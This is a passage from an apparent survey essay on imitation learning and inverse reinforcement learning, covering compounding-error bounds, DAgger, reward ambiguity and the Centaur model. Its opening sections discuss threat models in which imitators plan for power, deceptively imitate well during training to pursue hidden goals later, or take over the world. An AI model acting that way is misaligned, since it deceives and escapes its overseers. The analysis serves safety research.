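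The argument holds only if the imitator imitates well in the situations where it could do harm, and some of these may be unlike anything in the record. For example, no one has ever worked as thousands of copies at once. The argument also applies best to an imitator that samples. At low temperature, a chess model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached a rating of 1500. That is well within the human range, but the model no longer behaved like any of the people it had learned from.

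Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, worries that an imitator might learn to plan as humans do without learning what limits their plans. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible learner that favours simple explanations should learn to plan too, but it probably won't reproduce the human process exactly. For instance, a person may plan only a few years ahead, while the learner infers a planning process with no time limit, which would give it more reason to acquire resources and power. Krueger is uncertain how serious the problem is. He notes that the errors may be harmless and that designers might restrict the learner to models that can't plan in this way.

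Cohen and Hutter reply that the data would rule out such a planner. Even people who work extremely hard, such as engineers trying to make ever smaller chips, don't try to take over the world to be sure of succeeding. Suppose leaving out the time limit makes a hypothesis 20 bits shorter, which gives it about a million times the prior weight. Twenty recorded decisions would cancel that advantage if the unlimited planner were half as likely as a human to make each one.

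Cohen and Hutter's reply therefore depends on the record containing situations where the two planners would act differently. A clerk may never get an opportunity that a power-seeking planner would take, and such a planner might decide that doing ordinary work well is best for now. Records of many people in many situations make the reply more convincing but don't guarantee that it is right. Cohen and Hutter also assume that an advanced learner would correct a nearly right explanation whenever the correction fits the data better. Even if a neural network eventually does this, it might learn to plan before it learns the limits of human planning, which would matter if someone used it before training was complete.

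#### Simulated reasoning that acts for itself

Yudkowsky has also argued that a system that can simulate people choosing means to an end must be able to choose means to an end itself. In Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction of this argument, the reasoning inside the imitator leads it to gain control over humans, because that is the best way to reach its ends.

Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning procedure takes a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan. The plan does nothing until something carries it out. Suppose an imitator must predict how a clerk will try to win a promotion. The procedure receives the clerk's goal and options and returns a plan, perhaps to write a flattering letter to the manager. The imitator then writes the letter because the clerk would have written it. Imitating the clerk never requires giving the procedure a goal of its own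 or using it to plan how to gain control of the computer it runs on.

This is a good answer to the claim that simulating a planner is enough to produce a dangerous one. It's less clear what happens if the same planner also manages the imitator's own work, as in an argument Yudkowsky made in 2008. A good predictor may have to decide what to pay attention to, and the part that decides would have accurate prediction as its goal. Since more resources usually help with any goal, that part might try to take control of the world to get them.

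Cohen and Hutter reply that this part would have no reason to think its choices affect the world. In its experience, its choices would have affected only a computation that ends when the prediction is made. A model of the effects inside that computation would explain all of this experience, and extending the model to the outside world would add complexity for no benefit. The part would still know about the outside world, since it has to predict people, but it wouldn't know that its choices could change that world. This reply assumes that the part's goal ends with the current prediction. If training also rewarded choices for making later predictions easier, and the system's outputs influenced what it had to predict later, the part would benefit from learning about its effects on the outside world.

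#### Hypotheses that contain schemers

Christiano's argument concerns a universal predictor, which considers every program and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some short programs might describe whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve. In Cohen and Hutter's account, these beings might guess that a predictor somewhere is simulating them, and broadcast data that match what it is trying to explain. The program containing them would then predict well and keep its weight. At an important moment, the beings could broadcast a false prediction chosen to give them influence over the predictor's world. Christiano thinks it is possible but unlikely that the argument is correct for the advanced AI systems people will eventually build.

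The beings can't know which world the predictor is in, so they would have to pick one at random from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. Cohen and Hutter point out that a program could pick a world from the same range directly, without any beings. With or without the beings, the program would also have to specify which world the data came from and where in that world, so the beings don't make that part simpler. Cohen and Hutter conclude that the direct program is much simpler. They add that if it weren't, people should also believe that such beings are behind everything they have ever experienced.

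How much this matters depends on the difference in length between the two programs. If the program with the beings is 30 bits longer, it has about a billionth of the direct program's weight. Both predict equally well until the beings deviate, so their relative weights stay the same until then, and the predictor gives the false prediction a probability of about one in a billion. If the program with the beings is 30 bits shorter, the predictor would almost certainly make the false prediction.

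Cohen and Hutter argue that the direct program is shorter but don't calculate the length of either program. It may take a long program to define which worlds are important and exploitable, while a short description of a universe's physics might be enough to produce beings who work it out for themselves. A universal predictor ignores how long that would take. Christiano's scenario is much less plausible for any realistic predictor, which has limited computing time, because the program would have to simulate a universe until intelligent life appeared. An imitator that asks for help when its leading hypotheses disagree would also have some protection, because it would ask at the moment of the false prediction as long as the true policy was still among those hypotheses.

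#### Two other arguments

Adapted to imitators, Hubinger and colleagues' argument about deceptive alignment is that a network might come to contain an agent with its own goals. The agent would let the network imitate well during training so that training didn't change the agent, and would pursue its goals afterward. Cohen and Hutter reply that during training this agent would only approve the output of the part that imitates, so training would tend to replace the agent with something simpler or more useful. They acknowledge that their argument depends on the network's design and isn't conclusive.

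In a scenario by the writer Gwern Branwen, an imitator comes to treat its own text as the story of an AI taking over the world, and continues the story by taking over the world. Cohen and Hutter think this is unlikely unless someone deliberately starts such a story. Even then, they argue, the imitator would write what a human author would write, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. This reply is sound for an imitator that writes only what a human would, but a system that could fill in the steps human authors don't know would be writing something no human author would have written.

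### Imitators that also learn from rewards

Developers also train current frontier models with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs for their results. For example, the chess network in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) first learned to copy a stronger but slower player that searches many moves ahead, and then played against itself with rewards for winning and drawing. The second stage rewards keeping that player's habits only when they help the network win or draw.

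Cohen and Hutter exclude such systems from their conclusion. They regard reinforcement learners that plan over the long term as a serious danger, because training makes them as competent as possible rather than as humanlike as possible. A frontier model that starts as an imitator of people may keep many human habits after further training. But the fact that no human has ever taken control of humanity is much weaker evidence about a system that developers have also trained to succeed where people fail.

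## The view that one should model goals rather than copy outputs

Developers who train a system with rewards have to decide what to reward. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner instead infers the reward from the modelled agent's behaviour.

The best argument for this approach is that an agent with a goal changes its behaviour when its surroundings change. Suppose a driver takes the bridge to work every morning for a year, and then the bridge closes. The log has no entry for that situation, so a table of past responses gives no prediction. An observer who thinks the driver wants a quick trip can look at a map and predict the ring road:

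| Road | Minutes | Kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | 15 |
| Ring road | 25 | 30 |
| Village road | 35 | 18 |

A goal can also be much shorter to state than the behaviour it produces. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave the standard form of the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell as calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

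Economists use the same idea to predict the effects of untried laws. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has taxed new cars so heavily for so long that past data can't show what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) inferred people's preferences from the cars they owned and traded under the high tax. In their simulations, a lower car tax and a higher fuel tax benefited most citizens, raised more revenue and cut emissions. Other researchers inferred route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips, which Rawat and Rust report improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. In robotics, Osa and colleagues describe a four-legged robot that learned from demonstrations what makes a foothold poor, and could then plan its steps on different terrain.

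The main difficulty is that different goals can fit the same observed behavior. In the closed bridge example, a driver who wants the shortest distance would also have used the bridge every morning, but would now take the village road.

### Finding a reward that fits

Ng and Russell describe the agent's situation as a set of states. A *reward function* R gives each state a number, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward, with each step's reward worth γ times as much as the previous step's. The learner sees the policy and looks for an R that makes it the best possible one. If the agent always takes action a₁, R must satisfy the following condition for every other action a:

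(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_a is a table of the probabilities of reaching each state after action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state if it follows its policy. The condition therefore requires a₁ to lead to states that are worth at least as much, on average, as the states other actions lead to.

For a taxi driver who can be at the airport or in town and always chooses the airport, the condition reduces to R(airport) ≥ R(town). Rewards of 1 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 100 and 99. Rewards of 0 and 0 also satisfy it, because every action is then equally good. A reward of zero everywhere therefore fits any behaviour and gives no reason to predict one action over another.

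Ng and Russell call this degeneracy a key issue and suggest heuristics for choosing among the rewards that fit. The heuristics favor rewards under which the agent's action beats the next best by a wide margin, limit the size of the rewards, and add a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a light penalty, the taxi driver gets 1 for the airport and −1 for town. With a heavy enough penalty, every reward is zero again. These tie-breakers are reasonable, but under an agent's real goal, its action may not beat the next best by a wide margin.

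Later methods usually assume that the agent is *noisily rational*, meaning it picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. How often the agent makes mistakes then shows how strongly it prefers the better option. If another driver takes a 20-minute road 88% of the time and a 22-minute road 12% of the time, saving two minutes is worth ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 points. The zero reward no longer fits, because it would make the driver choose the two roads equally often.

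### Rewards that predict the same behaviour

Many rewards still fit a noisily rational agent. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all of them. If π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s, then every reward that produces this policy has the form

r(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)],

where s′ is the next state and ν can be any function that gives each state a number. Choosing ν = 0 everywhere makes the reward the logarithm of the action's own probability. The agent's "goal" is then to do what it usually does, which adds nothing to a record of its habits.

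More data from the same environment can't narrow the choice further, according to a theorem in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). Whether this matters depends on what changes later. Suppose one learner rates each road by its minutes, while another adds 100 points to every road that leads to work and takes 100 points off after the driver arrives:

| Road | Minutes only | With bonus | Minutes only, roadworks on bridge | With bonus, roadworks on bridge |
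|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −20 | 80 | −30 | 70 |
| Ring road | −25 | 75 | −25 | 75 |
| Village road | −35 | 65 | −35 | 65 |

Both learners predict that the driver takes the bridge on a normal day and the ring road when roadworks add ten minutes to the bridge. But suppose the bridge closes, and anyone who heads for it ends up back home. Under the minutes-only reward, the driver loses 20 points by heading for the bridge and gets no closer to work, so he takes the ring road. Under the other reward, he earns 80 points for each attempt and never reaches work, where the deduction would apply. If the second learner carries its rewards over unchanged, it will predict that he drives to the barrier and back all day.

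Rewards that differ only in this way give the same predictions when a penalty changes by a known amount, but their predictions can differ when an action starts to have different results. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is also undetermined for situations the environment never produces, and a new environment may produce them.

### Three explanations of one policy

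All these methods assume that the agent is either optimal or wrong in a known, random way, but people also make systematic mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what an observer can infer without knowing how rational the agent is. It splits the agent into a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into a policy. It assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and so can predict every action perfectly.

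Even then, quite different pairs fit. With R equal to minus the number of minutes, three of them are:

| Planner | Value of bridge, ring road, village road | Why it picks the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises R | −20, −25, −35 | It has the highest value |
| Minimises −R | 20, 25, 35 | It has the lowest value |
| Follows a fixed rule | 0, 0, 0 | The rule names it |

The maximiser wants a short trip and is good at getting one. The minimiser wants a long trip but always chooses the worst way to get one. The rule-follower has no goal. If the rule covers every situation, all three also take the ring road when the bridge closes, so no experiment on the driver's behaviour can tell them apart. More generally, any reward function fits any policy, because the planner may ignore the reward.

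Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward, doesn't identify a person's goal. Running a planner on its reward gives the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. If the policy takes 10,000 bits, a fixed rule that follows it whatever the reward, paired with a zero reward, takes only slightly more. Turning any pair into its opposite requires two changes of sign, so a person's real goal and its exact negative are about equally simple.

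They also argue that a sensible account of a person is longer than these odd accounts because it must state which choices are mistakes and by how much. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account must include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the whole result assumes a programming language that can express simple operations briefly.

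The theorem is compatible with using simplicity to predict. The shortest program that reproduces a driver's log may well compute travel times, and it would then predict the ring road correctly. But simplicity can't settle whether the driver wants a short trip. This matters for a system that acts on the driver's behalf, because if it adopted the minimiser's goal and pursued it competently, it would choose the village road.

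Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may believe her cards are better than her opponent's and want to win money, or believe his are better and want to flatter him by letting him win. These goals are exact negatives of each other. They would lead her to act differently if she could see his hand, so the ambiguity affects prediction here, although it never does for the three explanations in the table.

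### Assumptions about mistakes

People often agree about what another person's goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), either the designer can assume a model of how people act on their goals, or the learner can estimate one from data.

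A wrong assumption can make predictions wrong as well as judgements. If a faster tunnel opens and the driver keeps using the bridge out of habit, a learner that allows only for random errors will conclude that the driver dislikes the tunnel. When the bridge closes, the learner may predict that the driver will take the ring road, but the driver is now forced to look at a map and takes the tunnel. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors outside very narrow domains. How much error a method can tolerate therefore matters more than whether its assumptions are exactly right.

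Some mistakes can't be detected from an agent's actions alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that a biased agent in one environment can act exactly like an unbiased agent in another. For example, a gambler whose slot machine pays out 60% of the time, but who remembers a third of the wins as losses, will remember winning 40% of the time and so behave like a gambler with a perfect memory whose machine pays out 40% of the time. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell them apart, but giving each a written record of past wins would change only the forgetful gambler's behaviour.

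An agent that is still learning poses a similar problem, because its early choices reflect ignorance as well as preference. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that improve over time in specified ways. It proves guarantees for some methods of inferring such an agent's preferences and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

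### Data from several environments

Varied data can resolve some of the ambiguity without new assumptions about mistakes. One morning when roadworks raise the bridge trip to 30 minutes is more useful than another year of normal mornings, because a driver who wants to save time switches to the ring road, while one who wants the shortest distance stays on the bridge.

Some environments are more informative than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds with the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Even unlimited feedback in the first world doesn't rule out some rewards that fail in the second, but a reward learned in the second works in both.

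A learner can also settle for any reward that preserves behaviour. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes this approach to games in which one player responds as well as possible to another's policy. The goal is to find a reward that gives nearly the same best responses as the true one. Even this can be impossible if the record covers only one pair of policies.

Knowing the agent's goal exactly is still not enough if the observer doesn't know its beliefs. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI system that chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects correctly. It then gets patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a good level. Two causal models agree on everything in the data, including how blood pressure and success go together, but lead to opposite choices:

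| | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With second drug, one model | 20% | 80% |
| With second drug, other model | 80% | 40% |

Bellot and colleagues derive exactly when an observer can rule out at least one choice. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in the data. In the example, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

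Experiments can reveal beliefs too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents a theorem by Richens and Everitt for a certain class of agents with known goals. It shows how to extract an agent's causal model by making many small changes to its environment and finding the points where its choice changes. For example, if someone slows the bridge traffic minute by minute, and a driver who wants to save time switches to the ring road when the bridge route takes 27 minutes, the driver must expect the ring road to take 27 minutes.

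### Whether the imitator ends up with goals

A good imitator may need much of this machinery anyway. If 30 roads can each be open or closed, there are over a billion combinations, far too many for a log to cover or a practical table to hold. An imitator that takes the driver's route in nearly all of them probably has to do something like search the map for a quick way to work. It would then compute as a goal-directed agent does, even though its designer only meant it to copy. Richens and Everitt's method would also extract the same beliefs from a perfect imitator as from the driver, because both would switch roads at the same points.

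This narrows the gap between the two approaches, but the imitator is goal-directed only to the extent that the driver is. Greater ability should only make the imitator a closer copy, while it helps the driver get more of what they want. The imitator can also ask when it is unsure what the driver would do, if its design allows. If the driver changes jobs, an imitator that has stopped learning may keep driving to the old office, unless it has also learned how the driver chooses where to work. Krueger worries that an imitator might still copy the driver's planning without the limits on that planning.

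The two approaches also treat mistakes differently. A system that pursues the driver's goal takes the new tunnel, while an imitator keeps using the bridge, as the driver does. A goal model that includes the driver's flawed planner can reproduce this habit, but it then outputs the driver's policy and is an imitator too. To leave the mistakes out, the learner has to decide which choices were mistakes, which requires assumptions that it can't get from the driver's behaviour.

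## Whether small errors accumulate over a long run

A system that imitates an agent will sometimes act differently from it, whether its designer copies the agent's outputs or models its goals. Over a long run, the harm from such an error depends mostly on what happens after it.

*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learns to steer a car in a video game from recordings of a person driving. The program predicts the person's steering well, even on recordings it wasn't trained on, but when it drives, it soon leaves the road. At some point it makes a small steering error, and the car moves away from the middle of the road. The person rarely drove away from the middle, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back. The program is then more likely to make another error, which takes the car even further from the situations in the recordings. More recordings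 of good driving don't help, because they show the same part of the road.

### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1 point, and the agent always does the same thing after the same history. Let ε be the imitator's error rate, averaged over all the steps of the agent's own runs. The limit then follows in three steps:

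- Over one of the agent's runs, the imitator would make Tε errors on average, so the chance that it makes at least one is at most Tε.
- Until its first error, the imitator produces the same history as the agent would. Its chance of making an error when it is in control is therefore also at most Tε.
- Once it has made an error, it may lose up to 1 point at every step, or T points in total.

The expected extra cost is therefore at most Tε × T = T²ε. With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, this bound is 10 points. If errors had no effect on later steps, the bound would be Tε, or 0.1 points.

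A road with a single fork is enough to reach the limit. The agent always goes left at the first step, then follows the road for 99 more. The imitator copies it perfectly on the left road but goes right at the fork 10% of the time, so its average error rate on the agent's runs is 0.1/100, or 0.001. The data has no examples from the right-hand road, so suppose the imitator gets every step there wrong. It then makes 100 wrong moves in 10% of its runs, an average of 10 per run. Spreading the errors out doesn't help much, because an imitator with a 0.1% chance of leaving the road at each step, and no way back, still makes 4.9 wrong moves on average.

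### What one error costs

Some errors do little harm because the agent's policy would soon correct them. Suppose an imitator of tit for tat defects by mistake in the first of 100 rounds and then follows tit for tat exactly. Without the mistake, it would earn 300 points against any of these partners:

| Partner | Imitator's total | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 302 | +2 |
| Tit for tat | 250 | −50 |
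| Grim trigger | 103 | −197 |

The imitator makes only one error in each match, but against grim trigger the loss grows until the match ends. Better training on the later rounds wouldn't help, because the imitator already plays them as tit for tat would.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that an imitator's extra cost is at most uTε. Here ε is now the imitator's error rate on the histories that it produces itself, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the imitated agent acts from then on. If a driving error adds at most 3 points before the car is back on course, u is 3, and an error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps adds at most 0.3 points. If one error can send the car off a cliff, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again quadratic in T.

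### DAgger

To use this better bound, the imitator needs a low error rate on its own histories, many of which are missing from a log of the agent's runs. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to collect these histories by letting the imitator act and asking the agent what it would have done. The first imitator learns from an ordinary log, and each later one learns from all the data so far, including the agent's corrections to earlier imitators. The designer then keeps the imitator that performs best in fresh runs.

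The agent can also take control part of the time while an imitator is collecting histories. This helps early on, when a poor imitator would otherwise spend most of its time in situations that later imitators will never reach.

The guarantee compares the imitators with the best single policy in the learner's class. Let ε′ be that policy's average error rate on all the histories collected. After a number of repetitions roughly proportional to uT, at least one imitator has an extra cost of at most uTε′ plus a constant. The proof assumes unlimited runs in each repetition and a training method whose average performance approaches that of the best single policy. According to Bagnell, either DAgger finds a policy that closely matches the agent, or the collected histories become too varied for any policy in the class to handle.

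Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. Ordinary training on a person's laps produced a controller that fell off three or four times a lap, according to Bagnell, and more laps didn't improve it. With DAgger, the controller stopped falling off after 15 repetitions of one lap each. The theoretical guarantee requires far more repetitions. With only a few runs per repetition, the number required grows with the square of T, and a lap has about 1,000 steps.

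In *Super Mario Bros.*, the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The ordinary imitator often got stuck against an obstacle, a situation the planner never got into. DAgger's imitators got stuck too, but they learned how to get free from the planner's answers. The best of them travelled about 3,000 units on stages around 4,250 units long.

The gain was smaller in a test on handwriting, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses each guess to help make the next. DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The previous guess is only a small part of the program's input, so an error there has less effect on the next guess.

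The agent being imitated has to stay available and judge situations it would never have got into. A human driver also has to choose a steering angle without feeling the car respond, because the imitator is driving. Outside a simulator, the imitator's mistakes may cause damage while the agent is correcting them.

### How log loss can remove the dependence on length

Bagnell concludes that nobody can learn to drive just by watching someone else. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that watching can be enough under four conditions:

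- The true policy is in the learner's class.
- The learner picks the policy with the lowest total log loss on n complete, independent runs.
- The size of the class doesn't grow with the length of the run. This is usually true when one rule covers all the steps, and false when each step has its own rule.
- The total reward for a run is between 0 and a fixed number R, however long the run is.

Let |Π| be the number of policies in the class. If the agent is deterministic, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator's expected reward falls short of the agent's by at most

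8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The length of the run doesn't appear in this formula. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 recorded runs and δ = 1%, the shortfall is at most about 10% of R, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

Log loss helps because its total over a run measures how well the imitator matches the whole run. For a deterministic agent, this total is the negative logarithm of the probability that the imitator makes every choice the agent made in the run. If the total averages 0.1 across runs, the imitator completes a run without error at least 90% of the time. The shortfall from an error is at most R wherever it occurs, so the expected shortfall is at most 10% of R.

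The number of recorded runs needed to reach this point doesn't depend on their length either. Suppose there are 1,000 deterministic candidates, one of which is right. A candidate that differs from the agent in 10% of runs has a 0.9¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 1 in 38,000, of matching 100 recorded runs perfectly. The chance that at least one candidate this bad matches them all is therefore below 3%.

The quadratic bound is still correct. It is based on the error rate per step. A rate of 0.001 over 100 steps can mean that 10% of runs contain an error. Foster and colleagues instead limit the share of runs that contain an error.

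Part of the improvement therefore comes from judging whole runs, and log loss isn't always necessary for it. Foster and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for a learner that counts wrong actions, provided that all the candidates are deterministic and the chosen one fits every recorded action. If the fit is imperfect, an average of ε wrong actions per step can lead to a shortfall as large as RTε, whereas a total log loss within ε of the best possible adds a shortfall proportional to only Rε. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of log loss, because the first ε is an average per step and the second is a total for the run. Log loss has a clearer advantage when the agent acts partly by chance. For the unsteady tit-for-tat player, counting wrong actions favours an imitator that always cooperates, while log loss favours one that slips into defection 20% of the time.

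### How many demonstrations a longer run needs

If every step can earn up to 1 point, R itself grows with T, so length matters again. The table shows how the number of recorded runs must grow with T, according to Foster and colleagues' results, to keep the total shortfall below a fixed number of points:

| | Total reward has a fixed limit | Up to 1 point per step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic agent, one rule for all steps | No growth | Proportional to T |
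| Deterministic agent, separate rule for each step | Proportional to T | Proportional to T² |
| Partly random agent, one rule for all steps | No growth | Up to T² |

Partly random agents are harder to imitate because the learner has to estimate frequencies, and the error in those estimates shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. The last entry falls from T² to T if no single action can change the later total by more than a fixed amount.

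Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't improve on the first row in general, even when errors are easy to undo. Interaction doesn't make rare situations more common. For example, a situation that arises by chance in 1% of runs has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 runs, whether the agent or the imitator is in control.

Interaction can still help a great deal in particular cases. Suppose the agent chooses its first action in a very complicated way, but a simple second action can make up for any bad first action. A learner with only a log has to learn how the agent makes the first choice, because the log shows second actions only after the agent's own first actions. DAgger's imitator can instead choose badly at first and learn the correction.

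In another of Foster and colleagues' examples, the agent's action in one state would immediately reveal its policy, but the agent never visits that state. DAgger doesn't visit it either, because it only follows the imitator's ordinary behaviour. A learner that deliberately visits the state identifies the agent quickly, much as an observer who defects on purpose can tell tit for tat from grim trigger.

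The experiments by Foster and colleagues mostly agree with the theory. Each imitator was a neural network with the same design as the agent's, so the true policy was in the class, and they scaled rewards to keep the agent's average at or below 1. An imitator controlling a simulated walking figure did about as well in runs of 500 steps as in runs of 50, and an imitator of an Atari player did slightly better in longer runs. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, performance fell as the sequences grew from 10 to 40 symbols, but the agent's network also became more complex, so the third condition probably failed. The experiments provide less evidence about the choice of loss. In the two tasks where they report a comparison, squared error worked about as well as log loss.

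### When every candidate is wrong

Bagnell considers the first condition, that the learner's class contains the true policy, far too strict to assume in general. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that without it the error can again grow with the run's length T. They compare whole runs using *squared Hellinger distance*, another measure of how much two distributions differ. Even if one candidate is within ε² of the agent, minimizing log loss may select another whose distance is around Tε², up to a fixed maximum.

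A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a player cooperates throughout 99% of its matches and defects throughout the other 1%. The learner has only two candidates, both of which ignore the history. One cooperates with probability 0.999999 in each round and the other with probability 0.95. In matches of 100 rounds, they compare as follows:

| Chance of cooperating each round | Expected log loss per match | Chance of cooperating throughout |
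|---|---|---|
| 0.999999 | 13.8 | 99.99% |
| 0.95 | 8.1 | 0.6% |

The first candidate behaves almost exactly like the agent in 99% of matches. But it gives each defection a probability of one in a million, so the rare match in which the agent defects adds a very large loss. Log loss therefore selects the second candidate, which almost never plays a whole match the way the agent usually does. This mistake matters more in longer matches. In a single round, the second candidate cooperates 95% of the time, close to the agent's 99%.

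Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, over a run of T steps, any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can end up further from the agent than the best candidate by a factor of T, however much data it has. Their proof also covers some interactive methods, such as training a separate policy for each step on the histories that the earlier policies produce. However, the best candidate in their example is only 2⁻ᵀ away from the agent, so even T times that distance is negligible when T is large. They leave open whether there is an example where the error is not negligible.

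A learner can avoid the factor of T by comparing candidates on whole runs and limiting how much any one run can count. In the example, the first candidate would win on 99% of matches and lose on 1%, so a learner that scores each match between −1 and 1 would choose it. The general version, called the *ρ-estimator*, compares every candidate with every other, which is impractical for a large class. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better than the factor of T in general, even for a simple class of sequence models. For sequences of only two symbols, Rohatgi and colleagues can divide the factor by any chosen constant, but this takes more computation.

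### When actions are continuous

An imitator can exactly match an agent's choice between cooperating and defecting, but its steering angle will nearly always differ slightly from the agent's. Every run then contains an error, so a limit on the share of runs with errors is no use. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) show in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the effect of these slight differences can grow exponentially with the length of the run. For example, a one-millimetre deviation that grows by 10% at each step reaches almost 14 metres after 100 steps.

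The result holds even for *stable* systems, in which disturbances die away quickly both when the agent is in control and when nobody is. The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would make the other unstable, and the imitator can't tell from the data which system it faces. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems but would be a poor imitation. Any smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the expert well on the recorded states makes one of the two systems unstable, so small errors grow in that system.

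This argument is about the finished imitator, so it holds however the imitator was trained. It also applies to a system that infers the expert's goals from the same log, unless that system can experiment in the environment or already knows how the environment works.

The result does not always apply to more complicated imitators, even when the expert is simple. In *action chunking*, a technique from robotics, the imitator commits to several actions at a time, so it reacts less often to its own small errors. A *diffusion policy*, also from robotics, draws each action from a flexible probability distribution. In a simulation of one of their hard systems, Simchowitz and colleagues found that ordinary imitation drifted badly, a diffusion policy did better, and a diffusion policy that committed to four or eight actions at a time did better still. Doing nothing eventually did better than all of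 the learned policies, because the system was stable when left alone.

Better data can also keep errors from building up. If the expert keeps the system stable and its runs are varied enough, errors grow only to a limited extent under simple imitation. Without such variety, every method that relies on recorded runs can fail on a system that is unstable when left alone.

These are worst cases, and many real tasks may be easier. The walking figure in Foster and colleagues' experiments also had continuous actions, but its performance did not get worse when the runs were ten times as long.

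### When a finished log is enough

DAgger's success in the racing game is compatible with the theory because the guarantee for log loss didn't apply there. The steering was continuous, and the controller was a simple linear formula, which is unlikely to reproduce a person's steering exactly. DAgger showed that some linear controllers could stay on the track by finding one, but the person's laps contained little information to distinguish them from other linear controllers. The corrections added that information by showing how to recover.

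Text is a more favourable case for learning from passive data, because a language model chooses from a fixed list of tokens and uses the same network at every position. The main doubt is whether the network can represent the people who wrote the text, including what they knew but didn't write down. If it can't, longer outputs may drift further from what those people would write, and the remedies that work on whole sequences take a lot of computation.

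For a physical task, a designer who has only a log should look for recordings in which the agent recovers from varied disturbances. If there are few of these, asking the agent for corrections is probably worthwhile, as long as the agent could recover. When a single error does permanent damage, as a defection does against an opponent who plays grim trigger and never cooperates again, correcting it afterward is too late. The imitator has to ask the agent before it acts, as Cohen and colleagues' imitator does when its leading models of the agent make different predictions.

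## How well imitators trained on people and on AI models match them

Psychology experiments often record a person's series of choices and the result of each. These records are close to the logs of inputs and outputs in the theory, and there are enough of them to train an imitator of people. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) combined 160 such experiments into a data set called Psych-101, which has about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They wrote out each experiment as text, with the instructions followed by the person's choices and the results.

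Binz and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B, a language model made by Meta, to predict the choices. They used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They named the resulting model Centaur and published the work in *Nature* in 2025.

Centaur was trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. Its average log loss was 0.44 per choice, which corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a typical probability of 64%. The loss was 0.58 (56%) for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 (57%) for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

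It also did well on experiments that weren't in Psych-101:

| New experiment | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines to choose from | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

### The task or the pattern of answers

A low log loss doesn't show that a model has understood the experiment. If people usually repeat their previous choice, a model that uses only this pattern will predict their choices better than a coin toss, without any information about what the choices mean.

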